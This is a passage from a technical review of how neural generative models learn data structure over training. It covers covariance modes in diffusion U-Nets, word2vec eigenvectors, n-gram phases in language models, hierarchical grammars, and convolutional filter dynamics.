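Wang and colleagues checked these predictions in networks trained for 50,000 steps with Adam. U-Nets trained on 1,000 or fewer faces of 64 × 64 pixels mostly reproduced their training images, while those trained on 3,000 or more did not. If the memorisation time is proportional to n, a fixed training time should produce this kind of threshold, though the figure of 300 steps per image does not carry over to a different optimiser and dataset. At 3,000 images, the generated faces were smoother than real ones and closer to the average face, with too little variance along the middle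 and trailing modes. This deficit disappeared at about 30,000 images.

The linear theory predicted how much two networks disagree less well. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 images, its ranking of initial noise patterns by expected disagreement had a correlation of 0.33 with the measured ranking. The prediction uses only the covariance and the number of images, yet the correlation is well above chance. The measured differences were much larger than predicted, so most of the disagreement comes from nonlinear structure that the covariance does not describe.

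## Text and hierarchical data: short-range patterns before long-range structure

Text consists of discrete symbols, so a program cannot subtract an average sentence the way it subtracts an average face. Instead, it usually splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and encodes each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. These lists do have means and covariances. The means are the token frequencies, and the covariance between token i at one position and token j at another is

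Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that the correspondence continues at higher orders, where averages of products of k entries are the frequencies of combinations of k tokens.

### Word embeddings

The closest analogue of learning covariance modes one by one is the training of word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that assigns each word a vector, called its embedding. Training makes the inner product of two embeddings large if the words often appear near each other. The algorithm does not generate text, but its training can be solved almost exactly.

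Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation that is accurate for small embeddings, and chose weights that reduce the influence of common word pairs. Training then fits the inner products to the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

Here Pᵢⱼ measures how often words i and j appear within a short distance of each other, in either order. The numerator is a covariance, and the denominator makes it relative to how common the words are. M is 0 if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do.

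The eigenvectors of M take the place of data modes. If a is the variance of the embeddings along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then in suitable units

da/dτ = a(λ − a),

which is the equation of a two-layer linear network with a different time scale. From a small starting value a₀, the variance reaches half its final size at about τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀). Karkada and colleagues also derive, though not fully rigorously, that tiny random embeddings line up with the eigenvectors before they grow.

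Suppose "river", "bridge", "minister" and "parliament" are equally common. Each word appears near itself at twice the chance rate, near the other word on its topic at 4/3 of the chance rate, and near words on the other topic at 1/3 of the chance rate. The corresponding entries of M are 0.67, 0.29 and −1. The table gives learning times for a₀ = 0.001.

| Distinction | Eigenvalue | Time to half of final variance |
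|---|---|---|
| river and bridge versus minister and parliament | 2.95 | 2.7 |
| river versus bridge | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| minister versus parliament | 0.38 | 15.6 |

At τ = 8 the embeddings separate the two topics but place "river" and "bridge" close together. The fourth eigenvector, which has the same entry for every word, has a negative eigenvalue. The model never learns it, because a matrix of inner products cannot have negative eigenvalues.

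Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model and word2vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. In both models, the three leading directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The growth curves were also similar, although the directions in word2vec mixed slightly during training. On a standard test of analogies such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo", the simplified model scored 65.1% and word2vec 68.0%.

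Word2vec with unlimited dimensions would instead fit the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ). The best 200-dimensional approximation to that matrix, measured by squared error, scored only 8.4%. The logarithm is very negative for pairs of words that rarely appear together, so the approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. The unconstrained minimum of the loss is therefore a poor guide to what a model of practical size learns.

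Word analogies work when pairs such as France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo differ by nearly the same vector. Karkada and colleagues found that a few leading eigenvectors supply most of this shared difference, and that later ones can add more noise than signal. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains a similar pattern using artificial words defined by binary attributes. An attribute of strength s has an eigenvalue proportional to s, while a combination of two such attributes has one proportional to s². When all strengths are small and similar, single attributes have larger eigenvalues than combinations, so analogies are nearly perfect until the embeddings have enough dimensions to include combinations.

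The order of learning also depends on the loss. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a simplified next-token model with a squared-error loss learned its components in sequence, following the formula of Saxe and colleagues. With a suitably weighted loss, it learned them all at once.

Word2vec learns topics first partly because it ignores word order. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that a recurrent network trained to predict the next word learned to represent part of speech before topic. A likely reason is that the next word depends heavily on local grammar, which word2vec's counts of nearby words largely discard.

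### From single tokens to longer sequences

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. For the tests, they generated text with the same frequencies of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) as the training data but no further structure. Each token in the unigram text is independent of the others, and each token in the bigram text depends only on the one before it.

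The models' loss on unigram text reached its minimum first, then their loss on bigram text, both between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to use longer contexts, which are uninformative in artificial text. This test resembles the one Bardone and colleagues ran on denoisers with Gaussian clones of photographs.

Later in training, the losses fell again. By then the models predicted tokens better towards the end of an artificial sequence than near its beginning, which suggests that they were inferring the sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens. A low loss on bigram text late in training is therefore not evidence that a model still relies mainly on bigrams.

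*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), a larger study, avoided this complication by using natural sentences. It examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and compared the probability each checkpoint gave to a word with the word's n-gram probability in the model's own training data, for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in larger models.

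Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learned in the same order. When Michaelov and colleagues trained the three architectures on identical text, the models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. The order therefore seems to come mostly from the data and the prediction task. However, a correlation with n-gram probabilities does not show that a model computes them.

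Language models also rely on frequency in tasks that require knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained language models to compare entities and found an early phase in which they relied on how often the entities occur in text. It used controlled experiments to trace this phase to the very uneven distribution of entities, with a few being extremely common.

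### Number of tokens versus distance

A 4-gram involves more tokens than a bigram and also covers a longer stretch of text, so n-gram tests combine two kinds of complexity. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, varied only the number of tokens that interact, wherever they are in the text. They used a simplified transformer to build clones of a dataset. Its attention weights do not depend on the input, and each layer's output is squared before it enters the next layer. With n layers, this network can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so networks with two, four and six layers gave clones with interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

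Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and tested it on the clones. All the losses fell together until about step 6,000. The loss hardly changed after step 10,000 on the 3-token clone, levelled off at about step 30,000 on the 9-token clone, and was still falling at step 100,000 on the 33-token clone. A small next-token model and a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles showed the same order. The clones are approximate, because the sampling method may leave traces of the original stories in them.

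A two-layer version of the simplified transformer suggests why pairs come first. Suppose that it predicts a missing number x₀ from the other numbers in a sequence:

y = Σⱼ Bⱼ(xⱼ + hⱼ²), with hⱼ = Σₖ Aⱼₖxₖ.

The first-layer weights A form products of two inputs, which let the prediction use three-way correlations with x₀. The gradient for A is proportional to h, which is zero when A is zero. The second-layer weights B can learn immediately because a skip connection passes them the inputs xⱼ. B therefore learns the best linear prediction, which uses only pairwise correlations. For Gaussian data, A stays at zero. If the data contain suitable three-way correlations, a small A grows once B has developed. The analysis gives the order in which B and A learn, but not the learning times.

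### A small grammar

The random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar designed to study how phrases combine into sentences, which neither n-grams nor interaction orders describe. A hidden symbol at the top produces a sequence of s symbols at the level below, each of those produces s more, and after L levels the result is a string of sᴸ visible letters. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every hidden symbol has m equally likely rules, chosen at random when the grammar is created, and no two symbols can produce the same sequence. The m sequences a symbol can produce are called synonyms.

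A grammar with v = 3 and s = m = L = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Let the lower rules be

P → aa or bc, Q → ab or ca, R → ba or cb,

and the upper rules

X → PQ or RR, Y → QP or PR, Z → RQ or QQ.

One derivation from X gives PQ and then bcab. Of the 81 four-letter strings over a, b and c, 36 consist of two valid pairs, but only 24 of those also obey the upper rules. For example, aabc consists of the valid pairs aa and bc, but they come from PP, which no upper rule produces.

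A model that knew only the valid pairs and chose them independently would break an upper rule in a third of its four-letter strings. In a 16-letter grammar with the same numbers of symbols and rules, it would have to get seven higher-level choices right by chance, so only (2/3)⁷, or 6%, of its strings would be fully valid.

To learn the upper rules, a model has to identify aa and bc as synonyms, although they share no letters. It can do so from their context. The table shows the probability of each possible first letter of a string, given the second pair.

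| Second pair | First letter a | First letter b | First letter c |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa or bc (from P) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ab or ca (from Q) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ba or cb (from R) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Synonyms have identical rows, so grouping pairs with the same row recovers the hidden symbols P, Q and R. The model can then represent each string as two hidden symbols instead of four letters and learn rules relating those symbols.

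This context signal is weaker than the one within a pair. The dependence between two letters, measured by the square root of the summed squared covariances, is 0.19 for the first and second letters and 0.048 for the first and third. The second and third letters are neighbours but belong to different pairs, and their dependence is 0.028. "Local" in this model therefore refers to distance in the tree, which only roughly follows distance in the string.

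### How many examples each level needs

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated how much data a diffusion model needs to learn each level. The lowest-level sequences have no internal structure to exploit, so the model must simply see all vm of them. For the rules at a higher level ℓ, it has to detect a correlation between a letter and a group of symbols elsewhere under the same level-ℓ symbol. In large grammars, this correlation has a typical size of

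1/√(v³mˡ⁺²), with l = ℓ,

while estimates from n examples contain random errors of about 1/√(v²mn). The correlation becomes detectable when the two are equal, which gives

n ≈ vmˡ⁺¹.

The table gives the results for v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, leaving out constant factors.

| Level of rule | Letters covered | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,048,576 |

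From level 2 upwards, each doubling of the span multiplies the amount of data needed by m, because each additional level of random choices weakens the correlation. The amount needed still grows only as a power of the string length, whereas the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

The calculation assumes that the model has already learned the lower levels. With m = 8, a pair of first-level symbols has 64 spellings. A model that had not grouped the synonyms would have to estimate the correlation for each spelling separately, from far fewer examples.

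To test the prediction, Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets to restore strings in which random letters had been replaced. They then generated 1,024 new strings from each network and checked them against the rules at every level. Strings from networks trained on little data followed only the low-level rules, and they followed progressively higher-level rules as the training set grew. At intermediate training set sizes, the generated strings were locally coherent but globally inconsistent. A single network that received new examples at every step learned the rules in the same order during training.

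For two-level grammars, the number of training examples needed for half the generated samples to obey the top-level rules grew roughly as m³, as predicted. A simple algorithm that groups synonyms by their correlations needed a similar number, which is good evidence that the networks use these correlations too. However, the theory assumes, without proving it, that a network learns a rule once the correlation is detectable. The U-Nets also had an advantage over a general-purpose network because their layers combined letters in groups of s, exactly as the grammar did.

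### Evidence from natural text

Favero and colleagues also trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens. After 100 million training tokens, its samples were mostly jumbled words. After a billion, they contained plausible short phrases but few coherent sentences, and after ten billion they stayed coherent over longer stretches of text.

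Correlations between tokens in the generated text rose above the sampling noise first at short distances and later at longer ones. This measurement alone could be misleading, because long-range correlations are weaker and would cross the noise level last even if correlations at all distances were growing in proportion. Favero and colleagues confirmed the result by also measuring how well the model predicted text from contexts of different lengths.

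Natural text may only partly resemble a tree. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built next-token models that combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree, with hidden features learned from data. On TinyStories, these models came close to the best achievable loss for sequences of up to about eight tokens. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested. Das and colleagues caution that their training method may have caused part of the gap.

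### Why images and grammars have opposite orders

Generative models learn global structure first in the covariance modes of images, but local structure first in the random hierarchy model. In both kinds of data, nearby elements are generally more strongly correlated than distant ones. The order depends on whether the weak long-range correlations add up.

A tree with simpler rules shows this. Each symbol is +1 or −1. Each symbol below the root copies its parent with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. With two levels below the root and four visible values, the correlation is 0.64 between two values with the same parent (a pair) and 0.41 between values from different pairs. The covariance matrix has the following modes.

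| Mode | Variance |
|---|---|
| all four values together | 2.46 |
| first pair versus second pair | 0.82 |
| difference within a pair (two modes) | 0.36 each |

The global mode has the largest variance because it combines the correlations of all six pairs of values, which are all positive. By the inverse-variance law, a linear denoiser would learn it about seven times as fast as the differences within pairs. Models therefore do not always learn local patterns first when data is hierarchical. Images resemble this copying tree in that distant parts of a face tend to brighten or darken together.

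In the random hierarchy model, a symbol selects among arbitrary sequences instead of passing on its value. The correlations it creates between distant letters are therefore positive for some combinations and negative for others, and they average zero over random grammars, so they do not accumulate into a strong pattern across the whole string. The strongest usable signal is then the set of valid sequences at the lowest level, which the trained model needs in order to represent the hidden symbols on which the higher rules depend. A linear denoiser, by contrast, can learn each of its modes independently.

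Photographs can contain both kinds of structure. Broad shading is a sum of many small covariances of the same sign, whereas the arrangement of parts into an object is closer to a grammatical rule. A network could therefore learn overall brightness early and the arrangement of parts late. Early samples from an image model that Favero and colleagues trained did contain plausible parts that did not form a consistent whole.

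## Image networks: where the linear predictions hold and fail

According to the inverse-variance law, a mode with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long to emerge. Wang and Pehlevan tested this prediction on networks that break most of the assumptions behind it. They started with fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives input from every pixel, and then tested convolutional U-Nets.

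### Fully connected networks

The first dataset was Gaussian. Wang and Pehlevan drew the mode variances from a log-normal distribution, rotated the modes to random directions and generated 10,000 examples in up to 512 dimensions. The network had five layers, nonlinear activations, random starting weights and a single set of weights for all noise levels. At checkpoints during training, they measured the generated variance along each mode and fitted the emergence times to

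τ ∝ λ^(−α),

where the linear theory predicts α = 1. In 256 dimensions they found α = 1.08. In 512 dimensions they fitted rising modes, whose generated variance has to increase during training, separately from falling modes, whose variance has to decrease.

They then trained an eight-layer network on FFHQ faces of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 numbers per image). The samples showed the outline of a face early in training and fine detail late, but the exponents were less than half the predicted value. The last column of the table gives the extra training time for a mode with a hundredth of the variance.

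| Network and data | α, rising modes | α, falling modes | Time for a hundredfold lower variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | 1 | 1 | 100 times as long |
| Fully connected, Gaussian data | 1.05 | 1.13 | 126 or 182 times |
| Fully connected, faces | 0.48 | 0.35 | 9 or 5 times |
| Convolutional U-Net, faces | about 0 | about 0 | about the same |

The face exponents come from 57 rising and 2,914 falling modes. Few modes rise because only a few leading modes of a face dataset have more variance than the untrained network generates. Wang and Pehlevan excluded the remaining 101 modes because they started too close to their targets. A power law fits well within each group, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.92. The ordering also appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and animal faces.

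### A U-Net learns many modes together

The U-Net trained on the same faces behaved very differently. Its early samples had no facial outline, only locally coherent patches, which Wang and Pehlevan compare to the Ising model, a physical model of magnets in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. All the rising modes reached their targets at about the same time, and the falling modes came down together somewhat later.

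In this result, the rising modes, which have large variance, still finished as a group before the falling modes, which have small variance. Within each group, however, variance no longer predicted the emergence time.

### What a convolutional filter learns

A convolutional layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights, called a filter, at every position. Wang and Pehlevan solved the case of a single linear filter on a ring of N pixels, where the last pixel is next to the first.

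If the filter is as wide as the image, it can scale every Fourier wave independently. The factor for a wave of variance S then approaches S/(S + σ²) at the rate

2Nη(σ² + S).

This is the rate for a fully connected linear denoiser multiplied by N, with Fourier waves in place of the data modes. The factor N comes from weight sharing, because each filter weight acts at N positions and receives gradient contributions from all of them. Weight sharing speeds up the learning of every wave by the same factor, so the inverse-variance law still holds.

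Wang and Pehlevan connect this factor to the U-Net's fast training, but the comparison is not a clean test of that connection. In plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate also shrinks by a factor of N. They also trained both networks with Adam, which largely cancels any factor common to all gradients.

The filter treats all positions alike, so it can generate only textures with the same statistics everywhere and cannot, for example, place a face in the centre of the picture. Its samples approach those of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as a dataset containing every shifted copy of every training image.

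A narrow filter learns from small patches instead. Its weights approach their best values along the modes of the patch covariance matrix, again N times faster, and a patch mode of variance μ has the rate 2Nη(σ² + μ). As an example, take a three-pixel filter and pixels of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between pixels two apart. The strongest patch mode has variance 2.73 and gives almost equal weight to the three pixels. Another mode, with variance 0.066, contrasts the centre with its neighbours. At σ = 0.1, the filter learns the first of these about 36 times as fast as the second. (The third mode contrasts the left and right neighbours, and plays no part because the best filter is symmetric.)

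The inverse-variance law therefore holds for the filter, but not necessarily for the images. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels preserves 99% of the amplitude of a wave with a wavelength of 32 pixels, 95% at 16 pixels and 80% at 8. If power falls as 1/f², the longest of these waves has 16 times the variance of the shortest, and a full-width filter would learn it up to 16 times as fast. Every weight in the narrow filter affects all three waves, so they all change at once when the filter learns its first patch mode.

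No simple formula gives the emergence times for narrow filters, so Wang and Pehlevan computed the filters at successive training times from the patch statistics of FFHQ faces, generated samples numerically and fitted the exponents. A negative exponent means that modes with less variance emerge first.

| Filter width in pixels | α, rising modes | α, falling modes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.21 |
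| 5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Narrowing the filter first weakens the order of the rising modes and then reverses it.

### Local filters or many channels?

The first of Wang and Pehlevan's two explanations for the U-Net result is that its filters are local. Early in training, a single linear convolution with a small filter approximated the U-Net's output well, even though the network also contained attention layers that can connect distant parts of an image. Locality also explains why the first samples have coherent patches but don't form a face.

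This early locality is especially limiting at high noise, where sampling determines an image's layout. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* evaluates a formula for the best denoiser that uses only a local patch.

On unseen FFHQ faces, the formula in that 2026 paper reconstructs the clean image best with small patches at low noise and larger patches at high noise.

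Locality leaves several observations unexplained. The simulated narrow filters still learned falling modes in order, with exponents of at least 0.21, but the U-Net did not. Narrower filters also converged more slowly in the simulation, whereas the U-Net converged quickly. A three-pixel filter should reverse the order of the rising modes, but the U-Net removed it. Stacked layers may explain this last difference, since three successive filters of width 3 cover seven pixels, and the simulated exponent was close to zero at that width.

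The second explanation is the number of channels, which are the parallel feature maps in each layer. Wang and Pehlevan trained simplified convolutional networks with 4 to 256 channels and different depths on the same faces. Networks with 4 channels learned slowly and more clearly in order of variance, while those with 128 channels learned the modes almost at once. Depth made little difference. All of these networks had local filters, so local filters alone cannot remove the order.

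There is no theory yet of why extra channels should have this effect. The solved model has only as many channels as the image, and Wang and Pehlevan suggest that the effect depends on the ratio of network channels to image channels. With three colours, this ratio is 1.3 for 4 channels and 43 for 128. If extra channels only made every mode faster by the same factor, the exponent would not change. The measured exponent could still appear to be zero if all the modes emerged between two successive checkpoints, so the widest networks need very frequent measurements early in training.

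The comparison between fully connected and convolutional networks also does not separate the two explanations. The fully connected face network had 3,072 units per layer for 3,072 inputs, a ratio of 1, and the Gaussian networks had ratios between 0.5 and 2. A fully connected network many times wider than its input would show whether width can remove the order without local filters. For now, the most plausible reading is that local filters couple the modes and many channels remove most of the order that remains.

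### Covariance first, with its modes together

The U-Net result is compatible with the clone experiment by Bardone and colleagues, in which a U-Net relied on pairwise correlations for about 1,000 steps before it used higher-order statistics. That experiment compares the covariance as a whole with higher-order statistics and does not measure the order in which modes within the covariance emerge, so they could all emerge together during those 1,000 steps.

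The local filter in the early U-Net makes this reading more likely. A linear convolution, like any linear denoiser, performs equally well on photographs and their full Gaussian clone. It also exploits correlations between neighbouring pixels, which the mean-only clone lacks. A network that behaves like a small linear filter would therefore produce the first stage of the clone experiment while learning many modes at once.

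The timing of the two experiments is harder to compare because Bardone and colleagues measured the denoising loss on small greyscale photographs, while Wang and Pehlevan measured the variance of samples from a network trained on colour faces with larger batches. Tracking both quantities in a single training run would test the explanation directly.

### The assumptions one at a time

The linear theory assumes a linear network, small weights aligned with the data modes, full-batch gradient flow, separate weights for each noise level and unlimited data. The fully connected networks violated all five to some degree and still learned modes in order of variance, so no one of these violations alone can explain why the order disappeared in the U-Net. They may explain why the exponents for faces were so low.

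In the Gaussian experiment, a nonlinear network followed the linear law closely. This is an easy test, because the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data is linear. Faces are a harder test, and the exponents there were lower. Nonlinearity cannot be the only reason, because the simulated filter of width 25 is exactly linear and its exponents on faces were only 0.30 and 0.40.

The starting weights probably explain part of the difference. Under the EDM recipe, an untrained network that outputs zero generates a variance of 0.25 along every mode. Reducing a weak mode's variance to V requires correct weights at noise levels down to about σ² = V, which takes time proportional to 1/V. Wang and Pehlevan set the emergence threshold at the geometric mean of the starting and target variances, √(0.25λ), so the emergence time grows only as 1/√λ. Solving the one-layer equations from this starting point confirms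 the estimate. A mode with λ = 0.0001 takes about 12 times as long to emerge as one with λ = 0.01, which corresponds to α = 0.54.

For falling modes, the measured exponent of 0.35 is therefore closer to the linear theory than it looks. The same calculation gives α of about 0.9 for rising modes with variances between 1 and 100, so the starting point does not explain the measured 0.48. It also does not explain the exponent of 1.13 for the falling modes of Gaussian data, though that figure is less certain because those modes cover a much narrower range of variances than the falling modes of faces.

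Alignment with the data modes seems to develop early in training. Wang and Pehlevan wrote the covariance matrix of the samples in the basis of data modes and computed the diagonal's share of the sum of squared entries. This share rose quickly towards 1 in the fully connected face network, so the samples soon had little correlation between different data modes. However, the share is much more sensitive to strong modes than to weak ones. If three modes have generated variances of 100, 1 and 1, and the only correlation is a spurious one of 0.9 between the two weak modes, the share is still 0.9998.

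Practical training uses random batches, and usually Adam, instead of full-batch gradient flow. Adam could in principle erase the order in which modes are learned. It divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so if every mode had its own weight, all the weights would move at about the same speed. In the Gaussian experiment, however, the random rotation spread every mode over all the inputs, so each first-layer weight received a mixture of gradients from many modes. This may be why the exponents stayed near 1 under Adam with batches of 1,024.

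Wang and Pehlevan did not train the same network with both Adam and plain gradient descent, so their experiments do not show how much Adam contributes to the lower exponents on faces. Bonnaire and colleagues tested Adam's effect on when copying begins, not on the order in which the modes are learned.

Sharing weights across noise levels matters more in practice than the theory suggests. The EDM recipe draws ln σ from a Gaussian with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so half of the training examples have σ below 0.30 and fewer than one in 500 have σ above 10, but sampling starts at σ = 80. A network with separate weights for each noise level would hardly ever train the weights used at the start of sampling, whereas a shared network can reuse what it learns at lower noise. The exponents near 1 for Gaussian data show that sharing does not necessarily change the order of learning.

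The kernel theory of Urfin and colleagues also treats one noise level at a time, which they list as a limitation. Its two-part spectrum persists in a trained U-Net, but this does not test the order of modes within the shared structure.

Unlimited data is a reasonable approximation for the Gaussian experiment, which had about 20 examples per dimension in the largest case, but a poor one for small image datasets. Some of Wang and colleagues' U-Nets generated too little variance along the weaker modes, although they had trained for as many steps as the U-Nets without this deficit, so too few steps alone cannot explain it. Weak modes can therefore be wrong because the model was trained on too few images, and a single checkpoint is not enough to tell whether the cause is too few images or too little training.

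Wang and colleagues also found that more data made separately trained networks agree more closely, mainly along the leading modes. Along the middle and trailing modes, disagreement stayed about the same or grew as the datasets got larger.

### Agreement without the underlying structure

A model that reproduces the leading modes may still miss the structure behind them. Maillard and Goldt demonstrate this with two models trained on separate halves of a dataset. They define q as the overlap (absolute cosine) between the images the two models generate from the same noise, averaged over many noise patterns, and Q as the overlap between the two models' leading modes.

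In the simplest case, the data have variance 1 in every direction except one, which has variance 1 + β and represents the hidden structure. Q is zero until the number of examples per dimension exceeds 1/β², the same detection limit as for Boltzmann machines. If β = 0.5, this threshold is four examples per dimension. At that point the models have still learned nothing about the special direction, but q is already above 0.9 because it averages over all directions and a single one hardly affects it.

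Maillard and Goldt connect the two quantities to different measures of error. The overlap q sets upper and lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension. Q governs the final decline of the maximum-sliced distance, which measures the difference between two distributions along the direction where they differ most.

For photographs, Q is no longer a useful test of hidden structure, because low-frequency waves dominate the leading mode whatever else the images contain. Consider two Fourier coefficients with variances of 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Their covariance matrix has rows (100, 3) and (3, 1), and its leading eigenvector is close to (1, 0.03). Without the correlation, the eigenvector would be (1, 0). The overlap between the two eigenvectors is 0.9995, so Q is nearly the same whether or not a model has learned the correlation.

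To remove the effect of the power law, Maillard and Goldt divide each Fourier coefficient by its standard deviation before computing the leading eigenvector. In the example, the matrix then has rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), and its leading eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, depends on the correlation alone. They use Q* for the overlap between two models' leading eigenvectors computed this way.

A control experiment on CelebA supports the new measure. Maillard and Goldt shifted every wave in every photograph by a random amount. This preserves the power at each frequency but destroys the relations between frequencies that form edges and faces. The shift left q and Q unchanged, but Q* stayed near zero at every dataset size. On the original photographs, Q* rose sharply once the dataset was large enough. It rose just as sharply in samples from their own U-Nets and from those in an earlier study by Kadkhodaie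 and colleagues, while Q was uninformative.

Curves of generated variance have a similar weakness. In the two-coefficient example, a model that had learned both variances but not the correlation would generate 99.8% of the correct variance along the leading mode and 120% along the other, so both modes would look almost fully learned.

A linear convolution generates textures with uncorrelated Fourier coefficients. These textures can have nearly the right variance along many modes without containing a face. The simultaneous rise of the modes in the early U-Net samples may therefore show that the network learned the power spectrum quickly, but give little evidence of when it learned how the parts of a face fit together. Measuring Q* at successive checkpoints could separate these two kinds of learning. Maillard and Goldt varied the dataset size and left the behaviour of these measures during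 training to future work.

### Latent diffusion and diffusion transformers

Many practical image and video generators use latent diffusion, in which an autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller grid and the diffusion model learns to generate these grids instead of pixels. Some recent autoencoders produce 64 to 128 channels at each grid position, and some other encoders produce 768, compared with three colour channels in a photograph. If the ratio of network channels to input channels explains the U-Net result, Wang and Pehlevan expect the order by variance to become more relevant again for such inputs.

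The closest test comes from video. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Latent Spectral Biasing of Video VAEs for Superior Diffusability*, computed the covariance between the channels of compressed videos and followed how a diffusion model learned each of its modes. Their model uses flow matching, with a share s of noise and 1 − s of clean data. The correlation between the network's input and its target along a mode of variance λ is

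s − (1 − s)λ.

If s averages one half, the average correlation is (1 − λ)/2, which is −1.5 for λ = 4, zero for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that modes whose correlations had larger absolute values tended to converge faster. By this measure, a low-variance mode can be learned before a medium-variance one, contrary to the inverse-variance law.

The formula also suggests that training would go faster if a few modes held most of the variance. Liu and colleagues normalise the channels, so the mode variances average 1. If the variances are all close to 1, every average correlation is close to zero. But if 3 of 48 modes have a variance of 12, the other 45 average 0.27, and their average correlation rises to 0.37. When Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder to concentrate variance in its three leading channel modes, the diffusion model learned every mode more accurately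 and generated better videos. A fuller method, which also favoured low frequencies in space and time, made training converge three times as fast as the baseline.

The network may still have correlations to learn when the average correlation is zero. For λ = 1, it has to learn a correlation of −0.8 at s = 0.1 and 0.8 at s = 0.9. The analysis covers only the channels at a single position, so it does not show whether a latent model learns broad layout before fine detail. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* does not settle this either, because it measures what happens during sampling, not training.

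The evidence on diffusion transformers, which use attention instead of convolutions to combine parts of an image, concerns the amount of data. Wang and colleagues compared networks trained on separate sets of images and found that transformers agreed with each other more closely than U-Nets did at every dataset size. Transformers would be a natural test of the locality explanation because they lack the local filters that may tie modes together in a U-Net. That test requires the variances of generated samples at successive checkpoints, which neither the transformer comparison nor the video study reports.
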